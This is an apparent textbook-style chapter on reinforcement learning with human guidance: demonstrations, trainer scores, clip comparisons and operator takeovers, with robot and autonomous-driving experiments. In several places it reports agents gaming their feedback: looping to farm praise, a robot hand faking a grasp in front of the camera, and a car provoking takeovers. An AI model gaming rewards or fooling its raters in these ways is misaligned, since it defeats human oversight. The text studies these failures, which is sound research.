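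How much demonstrations hold a learner back depends on what it can discover through its own exploration. The Montezuma's Revenge agent improved on its recording but kept much of the same route. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents that learn without demonstrations typically discover a way to score that differs greatly from human play. DQfD started from recordings of only human play, the best of which scored 20,200, yet it outscored the learner without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps and matched it after that.

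## Human feedback and takeovers during training

People record demonstrations before training begins, so the recordings cannot show the agent how to deal with mistakes it has yet to make. A person watching the agent learn can respond to those mistakes as they happen, by scoring its behaviour (*evaluative feedback*) or by taking over the controls for a while.

### Learning from a trainer's scores

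TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is an early method that learns only from a human trainer's scores. The trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The software fits a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts the score the trainer would give action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. People need a few tenths of a second to react, so in fast tasks the software spreads each score over the most recent actions.

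Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that TAMER does not add up future scores because trainers already consider an action's long-term effects when they score it. In the corridor, a random agent's experience favours turning left for the small prize, but a trainer who knows where the corridor leads will praise the first step to the right. Once Ĥ is higher for "right" than for "left" in every cell, the agent walks to the goal, even if it has never received the task reward.

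The drawback of human feedback is that the agent depends on the trainer's judgement. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the task reward as poor in information but flawless. In Tetris and mountain car, their TAMER agents did much better than ordinary reinforcement learners in early episodes, but many of those learners later overtook them.

They therefore looked for ways to combine the two signals. They took two models of human trainers in the mountain car task, one typical and one the best of 19, and used each to guide SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. The table shows five of the eight combinations they tried. The first four names come from *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). The weight w and the probability p shrink by 2% after every episode, while c is constant.

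| Method | What the trainer's model changes | Result over 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + w·Ĥ(s,a) | Highest total reward |
| Control sharing | With probability p, the agent takes the action that Ĥ rates highest | Second highest |
| Reward shaping | The reward becomes r + w·Ĥ(s,a) | Better than SARSA alone |
| Q augmentation | Q(s,a) + c·Ĥ(s,a) replaces Q(s,a) everywhere, including in updates | Better than SARSA alone |
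| Potential | The reward gains c·[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)], with Φ(s) = max over a of Ĥ(s,a) | Little effect |

These results come from learners with low initial value estimates. High initial estimates can make a recommended action look like a mistake at first, which can also happen with potential-based shaping.

The potential Φ had little effect because a trainer's scores mainly compare actions within a state. If the trainer praises the best action equally everywhere, Φ has the same value in every state and the bonus is always zero. Most of the successful methods pushed the agent gently towards the trainer's choices and let that influence fade. SARSA alone did not reach the final performance of most of these methods, even with twice as many episodes.

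Knox and Stone expected the trainer's model to help most where rewards come late or where local optima keep the agent from finding the best solution. Their experiment did not test the second case, because every step in their version of mountain car gives a reward of −1 and the agent cannot avoid this penalty by standing still. Yu and colleagues caution that direct influence on the agent's actions may work best only when the human makes few errors. They propose a learner that tries several of these methods and increasingly uses whichever earns the most reward.

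### When praise makes looping pay

Treating the trainer's scores as ordinary rewards and maximising their sum often fails, and *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) shows why. Of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more praise than punishment. Eight of the Tetris trainers did so although their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

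If a trainer praises generously, an agent that can revisit states may gain more reward by looping than by reaching the goal. Suppose the scores on a loop average 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99. Looping forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise, so the last step would need a reward of more than 50 to be the better choice, but trainers in these experiments had only a +1 key and a −1 key. The bicycle agent that rode in circles exploited the same flaw in a programmed reward.

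Knox and Stone had 42 people train an agent over the web to cross a small maze, with the discount factor γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents with a higher γ reached the goal less often, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one loop with positive total reward. Knox and Stone also had agents maximise the human reward predicted by 19 existing models of mountain car trainers. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up never reaching the goal, yet they collected more predicted reward than agents with γ = 0.

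TAMER avoids these loops because it uses only the immediate score, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. But the trainer then has to teach every step. An agent that also considered future scores could learn where the goal is and find another route if the first one were blocked.

Knox and Stone made this possible by removing the end of the episode. When the agent reached the goal, it moved back to the start and kept collecting praise. Performance was then generally high for every γ below 1. However, their agent knew how the maze worked and updated its values for all 30 positions about 40 times per step. Agents that mainly updated positions near their own, as most reinforcement learners do, performed worse, probably because praise raises the values of familiar positions while unvisited ones stay at zero, so the agent has little reason to leave.

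### Scores that depend on the current policy

TAMER assumes that a trainer gives the same action the same score throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen bad behaviour gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, those who had seen acceptable behaviour gave it −18.3, and those who had seen good behaviour gave it −10.8.

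People therefore seem to score an action against what they have come to expect. The advantage measures almost the same thing, so MacGlashan and colleagues used the score f in its place. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), needs no critic and changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the step. Under this rule, a trainer can stop praising an action once the agent has learned it, because no feedback means no change.

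In TAMER, weaker praise can make the agent forget a behavior it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this once, it drove forward. The single reward was lower than TAMER had predicted, so its predicted reward for staying still fell below that for driving forward.

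With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at two that built on earlier lessons, such as driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. One of the researchers did all the training, so the experiment does not show how well an untrained person would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

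The convergence proof for COACH guarantees only a local optimum, and it assumes that the trainer's scores match the true values under the current policy. For a random agent in the corridor, the first step to the right has an advantage of about −0.05. A trainer who reported this number would give negative feedback for the correct move and lead the agent into the trap. COACH can escape only if the trainer praises the step because of where it could lead, and the proof does not cover such scores. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can also behave suboptimally under three plausible kinds of feedback, including advantages. They propose an episodic version and prove that it converges for all three.

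### Comparing clips instead of scoring them

People find it easier to compare two attempts than to give consistent scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network r̂ learns to assign a reward to every step so that the preferred clips have higher totals. If the predicted rewards add up to R₁ in the first clip and R₂ in the second, the model gives the first a probability of

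exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

of being the person's choice. Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 73%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices more probable, while an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the predicted reward. The person keeps comparing new clips as the agent improves.

Comparisons remove one cause of the loops described above. Adding the same amount to every step raises both totals equally and leaves the probability unchanged, so a trainer's general generosity has no effect. The software also rescales the predicted rewards to average zero. A loop can still produce reward if people prefer the clips that show part of it, which is one reason to keep collecting comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start in tests with simulated raters, they sometimes got a Pong agent that avoided losing points but never tried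 to score.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents using human comparisons of short clips of their behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed in Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. Human raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, which in effect shaped the reward, and the agent outscored A3C, a standard actor-critic method trained on the game's own score. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run.

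The method can also teach behaviour for which no reward exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contrasts this with a reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing. The formula rewarded backward rotation, with adjustments for height and other movements, and produced a backflip that the researchers judged much less elegant.

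Raters can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

### What happens to a takeover

Comparisons and scores only help if the agent sometimes does something worth preferring. A person who takes over can demonstrate an action that the agent never tries. The software selects the action with a simple rule:

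a = I · a_human + (1 − I) · a_agent

Here I is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use this kind of switch to train a robot arm, and one of their tasks is to press a bell from above without tipping it over. When the arm approaches from the side and the operator corrects it with a 3D mouse, the following happens:

1. The policy proposes a_agent, the operator overrides it, and the arm carries out a_human.
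2. The software observes the reward r and the next state s′. It stores them with s and a_human in a replay buffer for human data, which starts out with a few successful demonstrations. It also records the rejected action. Steps without a takeover go into a second buffer.
3. Each training batch takes half of its steps from each buffer. The critic moves Q(s,a_human) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would take in s′. This update leaves out the rejected action, because the arm never carried it out and its outcome is unknown.
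4. The actor shifts towards actions with high Q-values, including the operator's if the critic rates it highly.

Up to this point, the learner has no information that the operator was right. It treats the correction like any other action and adopts it only if the critic learns to predict a reward from it.

The length of a takeover therefore matters. Suppose an operator steers the random corridor agent to the right at the first step and then gives back control. The agent needs 19 more correct moves and almost certainly fails, so the critic learns to value going right at about zero and turning left still at 0.1. If the operator keeps control until the agent reaches the goal, the critic learns that the last step is worth 1. As the actor learns that step, the value spreads to the step before it, and so on back to the start.

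### Data from the states where the agent is stuck

Full-length takeovers like this one differ little from demonstrations. Takeovers have an advantage later, when the agent can do most of the task. Suppose it now moves right with probability 0.99 in every cell except the eleventh, where the probability is 0.01. It reaches the eleventh cell in 90% of episodes but reaches the goal in 0.8%.

Another recording of the whole route would add 20 steps, 19 of them in cells that the agent already handles well, whereas a takeover in the eleventh cell adds only the missing action. The agent then completes the remaining nine steps on its own 91% of the time, so the critic soon learns that the action leads to the reward.

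In terms of the slope formula, this agent often visits the eleventh cell but hardly ever tries the right action there, and the takeover makes up for that. The agent can also get into positions that an expert never would, such as pressing a peg against the rim of a hole at an angle. Recordings of experts don't show how to get out of these positions, but an operator can demonstrate it when the agent reaches one.

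A takeover cannot remove a local optimum that the supervisor mistakes for good behaviour. In the version of the corridor where a reward of 5 lies to the left, a supervisor who knows only the route to the right has no reason to intervene, so the agent will keep collecting a reward of 1.

### Copying the corrections

The oldest way to use corrections is to imitate them. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to reduce the errors that build up over an episode in behaviour cloning. DAgger runs the current policy, has an expert label each state the policy reaches with the correct action, adds these examples to the training data and retrains the policy. The loss then grows linearly with episode length instead of quadratically.

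In the earlier example, a clone that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps and never recovers loses about 19 steps in an episode of 200. If it learns from the expert's answers to recover within two steps, it loses only about 0.4.

In fast tasks such as driving, it is awkward for an expert to label actions without being in control. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when necessary, and only the expert's own actions go into the data. The policy learns to copy them whether or not a reward follows, so even a one-step correction in the corridor has an effect. But the policy can't learn to do better than the expert.

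### Treating a takeover as a penalty

Noticing that something is going wrong is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, uses the timing of takeovers as its reward. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. RLIF trains with RLPD, the off-policy method from the previous section, and needs no task reward. The critic passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.95, an action ten steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.6 if it always leads there, so the agent learns to avoid the actions that lead to a mistake as well as the mistake itself.

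Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with artificial experts of varying skill. An expert intervened with probability 0.95 when a separate value function rated its action clearly above the agent's. This setup represents a person who judges well but acts poorly. Luo and colleagues also tested experts that intervened at random times. A score of 100 corresponds to a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
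|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With weak experts, the imitation methods stayed near the experts' level, while RLIF far exceeded it. Random takeovers removed most of the benefit in walking and pen turning, which confirms that much of the information comes from when the expert takes over. Performance also fell when the experts judged the agent less accurately.

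The accompanying theory makes the same point. Let V\* be the best achievable value, V_exp the value of the expert's own actions and V_ref the value of the policy against which the expert judges the agent. The gap between RLIF and the best policy is at most

min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

where δ measures how large a mistake the expert tolerates before intervening and ε how often the learned policy differs from these two policies. For DAgger the first term is just V\* − V_exp. RLIF is therefore limited by the better of the expert's judgement and the expert's skill, and DAgger by skill alone.

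A human operator then used the method on a real robot arm. In 20 minutes, including resets and pauses, the arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance, and it succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth by hooking onto it, with a 95% success rate.

The penalty can create its own local optimum. Any behaviour the operator never interrupts earns 0, the highest possible return, even if the robot stands still. Operators therefore have to intervene when the agent does nothing useful as well as when it does something dangerous.

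### Corrections and task reward on real robots

A reward for completing the task avoids this problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combine such a reward with demonstrations and takeovers in a system called HIL-SERL. They first train a classifier to recognise success from camera images. It gives a reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. They considered shaped rewards but found them slow to design for each task and infeasible for some.

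Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. The RLPD algorithm takes half its training data from the human and half from the robot's own attempts, so the robot can improve on the operator's corrections if another action yields more reward.

The tasks included assembling a car dashboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms, flipping an object in a pan and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Policies reached near-perfect success rates on almost all of them after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. They succeeded about twice as often on average as policies trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast. An earlier version of the system used demonstrations but no corrections. Luo and colleagues found the corrections crucial for tasks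 that are hard to learn from scratch.

HIL-SERL has since become a common baseline. Mo and colleagues argue that it wastes part of what a takeover reveals, because it never uses the fact that the operator rejected the agent's action. Their method, OHP-RL, adds a term to the actor's loss:

β(s) · (‖ã − a_human‖ − ‖ã − a_agent‖)

where ã is the current policy's action and a_agent the one that the operator overrode. Minimising this term moves the policy towards the correction and away from the rejected action. The factor β(s) is the output of a small network that learns how much the operator's preference should count in each state. Where the operator took over, its training target is

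σ(Q(s,a_human) − Q(s,ã))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The target is above 0.5 if the critic prefers the operator's action, and falls below 0.5 once the policy's own action looks better. This works like a gradual version of the Q-filter, which stops imitating the expert at that point. In states without a takeover, training pushes β(s) towards zero.

Mo and colleagues compared six methods on a real robot arm. SiLRI trains a second policy to imitate human corrections and keeps the main policy close to it. HACO learns from takeovers without using the task reward. PVP\*, an adapted method, uses the critic to assign values to the corrections. The table gives success rates after training, measured without human help.

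| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP\* | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL clearly leads only in the ball task, and the comparison does not show how much results vary between training runs. HIL-SERL's 16% success rate on the sandbag is far below its rates in its original tasks. A sandbag changes shape as the robot lifts it, which makes both the grasp and the outcome harder to predict.

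The task reward was essential here. Without the reinforcement-learning part of the actor's loss, OHP-RL pressed the bell successfully in only 34% of attempts, and HACO failed at all three tasks. RLIF had learned two robot tasks from takeovers alone, but Mo and colleagues did not compare OHP-RL with it. When β was fixed at 0.5, about the average of its learned values, OHP-RL's success rate on the bell fell to 76%. The learned values were highest close to the bell, where an approach from the side could tip it over.

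They also tested cruder corrections on the sandbag, where the operator only moved the arm away from danger and didn't guide it back towards a good path. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Imitation works less well with these corrections because they no longer show how to do the task, whereas OHP-RL relies partly on the task reward.

Mo and colleagues report that learning becomes harder as tasks get longer, and that success rates are lower when success is hard to recognise in the camera images. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes newer systems that use takeovers to fine-tune vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It points out that these systems must still learn the whole task through reinforcement learning, and proposes dividing tasks into stages.

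## Human guidance in autonomous driving

Driving suits human guidance for several reasons. Crashes are harmful, and agents that learn by trial and error crash often. In one simulator study described below, an unguided agent had nearly 2,800 collisions during training. Good driving is also hard to express as a reward, as the agents that waited at green lights showed. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 review by Knox and colleagues that found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards it examined, and a survey in which 89% of expert practitioners considered their own reward design suboptimal. Most adults, however, can show a car what to do, and the steering wheel gives them an easy way to take over.

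### The Hug-DRL experiments

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, recruited 40 people aged 21 to 34 to guide a learning agent called Hug-DRL. The participants sat in a driving simulator with three screens and a steering wheel, which ran the CARLA traffic simulator. The car had to overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road, avoid pedestrians and reach a finishing line. The agent controlled only the steering, and it received a 45-by-80-pixel image that marked each type of object. At every step, it was penalized for being close to the road's edge or to a vehicle ahead, and for jerky steering. A crash added a further penalty and ended the episode.

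Participants took over whenever they thought it necessary, by turning the wheel more than 5 degrees. The agent regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

Hug-DRL builds on TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The human's steering goes into the replay buffer and trains the critics like any other action. On steps where a human steered, the actor also has an imitation term in its loss:

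−Q(s,μ(s)) + ω · (a_human − μ(s))²

Here μ(s) is the steering angle that the actor would choose. The weight ω depends on how much better the critic thinks the human's action is:

ω = λᵏ · (max[exp(Q(s,a_human) − Q(s,μ(s))), 1] − 1)

where k is the number of the episode and λ is slightly below 1. If the critic rates the human's action 0.5 higher than the actor's, the part in brackets is 0.65. If the difference is 1, it is 1.72, and if the actor's action is at least as good, it is zero. The factor λᵏ makes imitation fade as training goes on. Like the learned weight in OHP-RL, this is a graded version of the Q-filter. As printed, the formula takes the largest value in the replay buffer, which would give all corrections the same weight, but Wu and colleagues describe the weight as distinguishing good corrections from bad ones.

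They compared Hug-DRL with three other reinforcement learners:

- **IA-RL** imitates the human with a fixed weight and ignores the critic when it updates the actor on human-guided steps.
- **HI-RL** trains the critic on the human's actions but leaves the actor's loss unchanged.
- **TD3 alone** receives no guidance during training.

All of them started from a policy that Wu and colleagues had first trained by imitation. Ten licensed drivers practised for 30 minutes and then guided each of the three guided learners, without knowing which was which. Training lasted 500 episodes, and the drivers could watch and intervene in only 30 of every 100. Wu and colleagues then tested the trained agents and two imitation learners, DAgger and behaviour cloning, in five new scenarios, such as an empty road and a road with motorcycles and a bus.

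| Method | Average training reward | Average episode length (steps) | Success in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | −0.488 | 85.1 | 100% |
| IA-RL | −0.550 | 78.0 | 65.3% |
| HI-RL | −0.586 | 81.5 | 76.9% |
| TD3 alone | −0.597 | 64.1 | 84.6% |
| DAgger | – | – | 84.6% |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 73.1% |

During training, Hug-DRL earned significantly more reward than the other three methods. Its episodes were also much longer than those of TD3 alone, meaning it drove further before crashing, but its lead over HI-RL in episode length could be due to chance (p = 0.32). The training averages include steps when a person was steering, so they overstate how well the guided agents drove by themselves.

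In the new scenarios, IA-RL and HI-RL did worse than the agent without guidance. Wu and colleagues suggest that some poor human actions disturbed the training data and made these two agents less robust, but they did not test this explanation.

The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with 26 runs per method, which would mean that TD3 alone had only two more successes than HI-RL, and Hug-DRL had four more than TD3 alone. If two methods were equally good, a gap of four successes would still arise by chance about one time in nine.

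### How much the participants steered

When ten participants could watch 30 of every 100 episodes, they steered for 14.9% of all steps. They steered for 25% of the steps when they trained an agent while watching continuously. They rated their workload at 1.9 out of 5 for intermittent guidance and 3.7 for continuous guidance.

The average reward in the parts of training without human steering was −0.42 with intermittent guidance and −0.26 with continuous guidance. Wu and colleagues found that this difference was not significant (p = 0.064) and recommend the intermittent mode because it is less tiring. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of continuous guidance.

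The same problem affects their finding that guidance does not require skilled drivers. Ten new participants, five of them without a driving licence, guided the agent without practising first. Their agents' reward averaged −0.48 over all of training, compared with −0.21 for the practised group, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). The unpractised group's agents still earned significantly more than agents trained without guidance.

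### When the critic learns and the actor does not

In another experiment, 15 participants tried to improve an agent that had already learned the task with ordinary TD3. They could intervene during the first 10 episodes, and the agent then drove for 20 more without help. While participants could intervene, the three guided methods had similar average rewards, between 1.02 and 1.06. Afterwards, Hug-DRL averaged 0.92, IA-RL 0.76 and HI-RL 0.19.

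Wu and colleagues attribute HI-RL's failure to a mismatch between its critic and its actor. The critic learns from the human's action, but the actor's updates depend only on how the critic's estimate changes near the actor's own action. If the two actions are far apart, the actor may never move towards the better one.

Suppose steering runs from 0 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the actor chooses 0.3, which the critic values at 1. A person steers to 0.7, and the critic learns to value that at 2. Between the two, the critic's estimate falls steadily to 0.9 at 0.5, then rises. Steering slightly to the right of 0.3 lowers the estimate, so the actor stays at 0.3 no matter how highly the critic values 0.7.

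Hug-DRL's imitation term can pull the actor across this dip. Ignoring the decay factor, the term's weight ω starts at e¹ − 1 = 1.72, so the pull to the right is 2 · 1.72 · 0.4 = 1.38. The critic's estimate falls by only 0.5 per unit of steering, so the actor moves right. At a steering value of 0.5, the pull is still 0.8, and from there the critic's estimate also rises to the right. A deeper or steeper dip would need a larger weight.

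This local optimum differs from the one in the corridor, where going right really is worth less to a random agent. Here the critic already assigns a higher value to the better action, but the actor cannot reach it in small steps. The problem arises because steering is continuous, whereas an agent that could only go left or right would compare the two estimates directly.

The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. Wu and colleagues plot the critic's estimates for every steering angle at a single moment in one participant's session. In these plots, HI-RL's actor stays away from the new peak, while Hug-DRL's moves to it. This shows that the mismatch can happen, but not how often. HI-RL's results after the guidance ended also varied widely (standard deviation 1.01), so some of its agents may have escaped. Wu and colleagues say the mismatch is rare when an agent trains from scratch, because the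 critic then adapts more easily.

### Reward shaping in the same task

Wu and colleagues also tested whether shaping helps an agent that already has human guidance. They tried one bonus for distance from the starting point and another, taken from an exploration method called Never Give Up, for reaching unfamiliar situations. Each version of the reward had five participants. Episodes lasted 55.4 steps on average without shaping, 57.2 with the distance bonus and 61.0 with the exploration bonus. They concluded that shaping made no significant difference, but they give no p-value for this comparison.

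Five participants per version are too few to show that shaping has no effect. Hug-DRL without shaping averaged 55 steps here but 85 in the main experiment. Wu and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is much larger than any difference between the rewards. The original reward already penalised closeness to obstacles and road edges at every step, so the bonuses may have added little. Training the policy by imitation beforehand had a clearer effect, raising the average reward from −0.64 to −0.53 (p = 0.005).

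The paper calls the distance bonus potential-based, but its formula does not match the definition. A potential-based bonus would reward roughly the distance gained in each step. The paper's bonus instead adds the whole distance from the start at every step, so a car that stays 50 metres along the road collects a bonus of 50 on each step until the episode ends. The invariance theorem does not cover this bonus, so the experiment provides little evidence about potential-based shaping.

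### A second test against an unguided agent

In a follow-up, *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the same group tested guided driving on two harder tasks, turning left across traffic at a junction without signals and steering through congestion on a motorway. The guidance came from a model trained to imitate human participants, so every learner received the same kind of help. The new method, PHIL, replays a human action more often when the critic rates it well above the agent's own. It also subtracts 10 from the reward at the start of each takeover.

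PHIL learned fastest in the left-turn task and reached the other methods' best final reward in fewer than 50 episodes. TD3 without guidance struggled to improve in this task. After training, each agent drove 50 times in each of six scenarios, some with added noise or heavier traffic. PHIL had the highest success rate in all six.

The unguided agent, however, performed about as well as the follow-up's versions of IA-RL and HI-RL, despite its unstable training. So in both studies, these simpler forms of guidance sped up learning but did not produce a better driver than TD3 alone. Whether guidance improved the final driver depended on how the learner used it.

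### Using takeovers instead of a reward

Hug-DRL and PHIL still need a hand-written reward. Later methods remove it and learn what counts as good driving from human takeovers. HACO (human-AI copilot optimisation), which Li, Peng and Zhou introduced in 2022, has a critic that learns *proxy values* in place of the returns that a task reward would normally define. When a person takes over, training raises the proxy value of the person's action and lowers that of the action the person rejected.

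Proxy value propagation (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) trains the critic toward fixed targets of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the rejected one. Ordinary updates with a reward of zero then pass these values back to earlier steps, as RLIF does with its penalty. The agent therefore also learns from driving that nobody interrupted.

Assigning high values to human actions can give the agent a perverse incentive to get into situations where the human steers. Huang and colleagues observed this when they removed the penalty for takeovers from HAIM-DRL, a method similar to HACO. The agent drove straight towards the edge of the road, where the human had to take over and supply highly valued actions. Without human help, it reached its destination in only 2% of tests.

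A fixed cost of 1 for each takeover failed in the opposite way. The agent learned to stay at its starting point, and its success rate was again 2%. HACO and HAIM-DRL avoid both outcomes with a cost that depends on how much the two actions differ:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the human's)

The angle is between the agent's action and the human's, each treated as an arrow with steering and acceleration as its coordinates. Suppose the agent chooses 0.2 for steering and 0.5 for acceleration. If the human chooses 0.4 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.04. If the human keeps the steering at 0.2 but brakes with −0.5, the penalty is 1.72. The agent therefore receives a small penalty when a takeover was hardly necessary. Huang and colleagues ran each of these variants only once, but the drop in success rate from 85% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

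### Safety and human data in simulation

HAIM-DRL adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car, using a standard traffic model to predict how the agent's actions will change the speed of the following vehicles. One driver with seven years of experience supervised the training in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates many different roads. Huang and colleagues trained the car on 50 scenarios with traffic and obstacles, then tested it on new ones.

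Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used the same simulator to test H-DSAC, which extends proxy value propagation. H-DSAC's critic predicts a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, so it can represent uncertainty about an action's outcome. They trained the agent on 20 scenarios and tested it on 10 others.

The table combines both studies, but their scenarios and human drivers differed, so comparisons are only reliable within each study. The figures for HACO and proxy value propagation come from reruns in these studies rather than the original papers. SAC and its variant DSAC learned from a hand-written reward without human guidance.

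| Study | Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a human | Collisions in training | Collisions per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | SAC with collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,780 | 0.87 | 83% |
| | HACO | 30,000 | 8,369 | 30 | 0.78 | 83% |
| | HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 7,759 | 30 | 0.76 | 85% |
| | Human driver | – | – | – | 0.03 | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | DSAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
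| | Proxy value propagation | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| | H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| | Human driver | – | – | – | 0.39 | 97% |

The guided agents matched or slightly beat the unguided ones in success rate with a small fraction of the experience. HAIM-DRL trained for about 65 minutes, compared with about 42 hours for SAC. The human drove 26% of the steps in HAIM-DRL's training.

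The guided agents also had far fewer collisions in total during training, but much of this difference comes from their shorter training. Per 1,000 steps, HAIM-DRL had about 1.0 collisions and SAC about 2.8. In the other study, H-DSAC had 0.6 and DSAC 7.4. The large reduction in total collisions would still matter to a team training a physical car, since every collision causes damage.

The trained agents were much less safe than their few collisions during training suggest. With no human to intervene, HAIM-DRL collided 0.76 times per test episode, about 25 times as often as its human supervisor. Low collision counts during training partly reflect the supervisor's skill, because the supervisor prevents many of the agent's mistakes from ending in a crash.

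HAIM-DRL's lead over HACO is too small to mean much with three training runs per method. But when Huang and colleagues removed HAIM-DRL's traffic penalty, the rate of disturbances to following traffic rose from 0.023 to 0.035, while the success rate stayed at 85%.

HAIM-DRL and HACO were also trained in one CARLA town and tested in another. After 8,000 steps, HAIM-DRL succeeded in 38% of tests and HACO in 35%. PPO, without human guidance, reached 35% after 500,000 steps, but with about seven times as many safety violations in the test. Guidance again greatly reduced the number of training steps needed, though none of these agents drove reliably.

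### Training on real roads

Li and colleagues then trained H-DSAC on a physical vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles in 240 directions, the same format as in the simulator. A human driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The car received no task reward. Training did not stop for new episodes, so the car kept driving until it had completed 100,000 steps, or a little under three hours at ten decisions a second.

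For the first 10,000 steps the car behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. Takeovers then became rarer until about step 50,000, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic and the rate rose temporarily. By step 80,000 the car could complete the training route without help. In tests on that route, it stopped for a crossing pedestrian and made a sharp turn. On a second route it had not trained on, it passed a stationary vehicle and drove through a busy intersection.

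This shows that a vehicle can learn a useful policy on real roads within hours, without a reward formula or prior training in a simulator. But Li and colleagues describe individual manoeuvres without reporting how many test drives succeeded or how often the car came close to a crash. They also trained no other method on the vehicle, so the road experiment does not show how much H-DSAC's design contributed.

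### Rewinding mistakes and correcting existing drivers

In a simulator, a human supervisor can let the agent fail, then rewind and show it what it should have done, whereas on a real road the supervisor has to act before a crash. *ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to automated parking. Its photorealistic 3D scenes are built from laser and camera scans of real garages, which reduces the difference between the simulator's images and those from a real car's cameras.

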